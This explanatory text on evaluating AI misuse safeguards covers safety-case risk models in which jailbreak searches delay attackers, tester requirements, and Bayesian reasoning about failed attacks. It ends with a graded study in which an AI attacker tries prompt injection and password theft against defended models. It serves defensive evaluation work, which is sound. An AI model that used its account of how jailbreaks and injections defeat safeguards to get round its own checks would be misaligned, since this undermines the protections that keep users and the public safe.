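A developer can use all these results to decide whether to release a model by building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from older fields, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. The argument can rest entirely on the model being unable to do anything dangerous, but once that is no longer true, it has to rest on safeguards.

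*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical company. It considers attackers who are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Paid testers then try to get those answers from the protected model, and the company records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. The company measures some safeguards separately, such as banning accounts, and adds the delay they would cause an attacker.

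The next step converts hours into risk. The expected harm in a year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying. Safeguards don't change what the model can do in this calculation. They delay it, so that an attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and by then many have given up. What matters for the decision is the uplift, which is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if the company had never released it.

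In an invented example, ten people try to do something terrible each year, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding if they complete the work. With an unprotected model the work takes 20 weeks, and 40% of them would persist that long. Safeguards add 30 weeks of searching for jailbreaks, and only 5% would persist for the full 50 weeks. With no model the work takes 60 weeks, and 3% would persist. The expected number of successes per year is 0.4 with the unprotected model, 0.05 with the protected one and 0.03 with none. The uplift from the model is therefore 0.37 successes per year without safeguards and 0.02 with them.

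Suppose the testers were weaker than real attackers, and the safeguards really add only 10 weeks. If 25% of people would persist for 30 weeks, the expected number of successes is 0.25 and the uplift is 0.22, eleven times the company's estimate. Much of the safety case therefore depends on the quality of the testers. Clymer and colleagues ask that testers be more competent than the attackers in question, have at least the same resources, earn a lot for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. They also ask that the company not train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the ordinary process of fixing flaws, because otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping those testers in particular.

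The argument has to stay true after release, and AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* warns that new attack methods will appear and more people will try them. The company that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its testers working, lets them buy jailbreaks on the black market, and promises to respond within a month if the estimated risk approaches its limit. In their simulation, a month is fast enough because the risk takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises that slowly only because the simulated attackers need a long time to finish. If an attacker needed only a few questions and an afternoon to cause harm, the company would respond far too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

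They also call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. Nobody knows how many people would persist for 50 weeks. If the baseline includes help from other companies' models, a company's uplift shrinks whenever a rival releases a model that is easy to misuse. That may be the right way to measure what one release adds, but every company could then pass its own test while the total risk kept rising.

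The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a more general procedure that doesn't need such numbers. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it, and what assumptions apply. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The Institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or at least check it. It accepts tests on existing datasets as evidence, along with red-teaming and automated attacks. Because dataset tests rule out so little, a safety case that relied mainly on them would be weak even if it followed every step.

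### Whether a failed attack means anything

A failed attack may show only that the attacker was weak. Against Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 won 3 of 105 contests as the attacker, while another copy of Opus won 15. Someone who had tested Opus only with GPT-5.4 would have thought it about five times safer than it was. Some attacking models also refuse to write certain attacks, so a failed attack may reflect the attacker's safety training more than the defender's.

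A failed attack can still be evidence that a control is strong, and the evidence is stronger if the attack was likely to break a weak control. Suppose a control is equally likely to be weak or strong, and a strong control always holds. If an attack that breaks nine in ten weak controls fails, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the control is weak drops from 50% to 9%. If the attack breaks only one in ten weak controls, its failure lowers that chance to just 47%. Trying the attack on other systems first is therefore important, because a method that has broken most defences of the same type is a serious test of the next one.

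Tests can show that a control is unlikely to fail against known ways of searching for attacks, but breaking a new kind of control may take a new kind of attack, as it did with the SIDH key exchange. Only a proof can go further than tests, and most AI safeguards have none. A careful claim should therefore cover only attackers no better than those who have already tried to break the safeguard.

One successful attack shows that a control can be broken, but the control may still make attacks rarer or harder to carry out.

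### Grading a claim

Jain and colleagues report that adding one paragraph to the defending model's instructions cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph tells the model to trust the main part of what it reads over later additions that contradict it. In the conference paper scenario, successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none.

The attacker was Opus 4.6, which had up to 15 tries and got feedback after each. Because it adapted, the test is better evidence than a replay of old attacks. But it was given only the goal and the earlier results, not the new paragraph, so the test was a generic search with few tries. The comparison is otherwise well designed. The same attacker was run against the model with and without the paragraph, in three separate batches, and a broader scoring rule changed only one result.

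The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because only Gemini's 15 contests tested the paragraph. Gemini originally lost 13 of its 15, while the other two models lost none. Zero losses in 15 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 18%. Even a fall from 87% to 18% would be large, though, and Gemini's losses also fell from 10 in 15 to none in a scenario about a game merchant.

Attackers obtained the passwords in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph, so an attacker satisfied with either kind of damage could switch to stealing passwords. It is also unclear whether the paragraph makes the model less helpful to ordinary users. In a small trial with harmless tasks, a judge found 23 of 30 answers helpful with the paragraph and 22 without it. But the researchers didn't keep the questions, so nobody can tell whether any involved a genuine correction that arrived late, which the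 paragraph tells the model to distrust.

The claim would deserve a higher grade if the paragraph had held up against attackers who had read it and had a few hundred tries, because defences that rely on added instructions have mostly failed against such attackers. There is good evidence that the paragraph protects Gemini 2.5 Pro against a short automated attack in two scenarios, but very little evidence that it would stop an attacker who knew about it.
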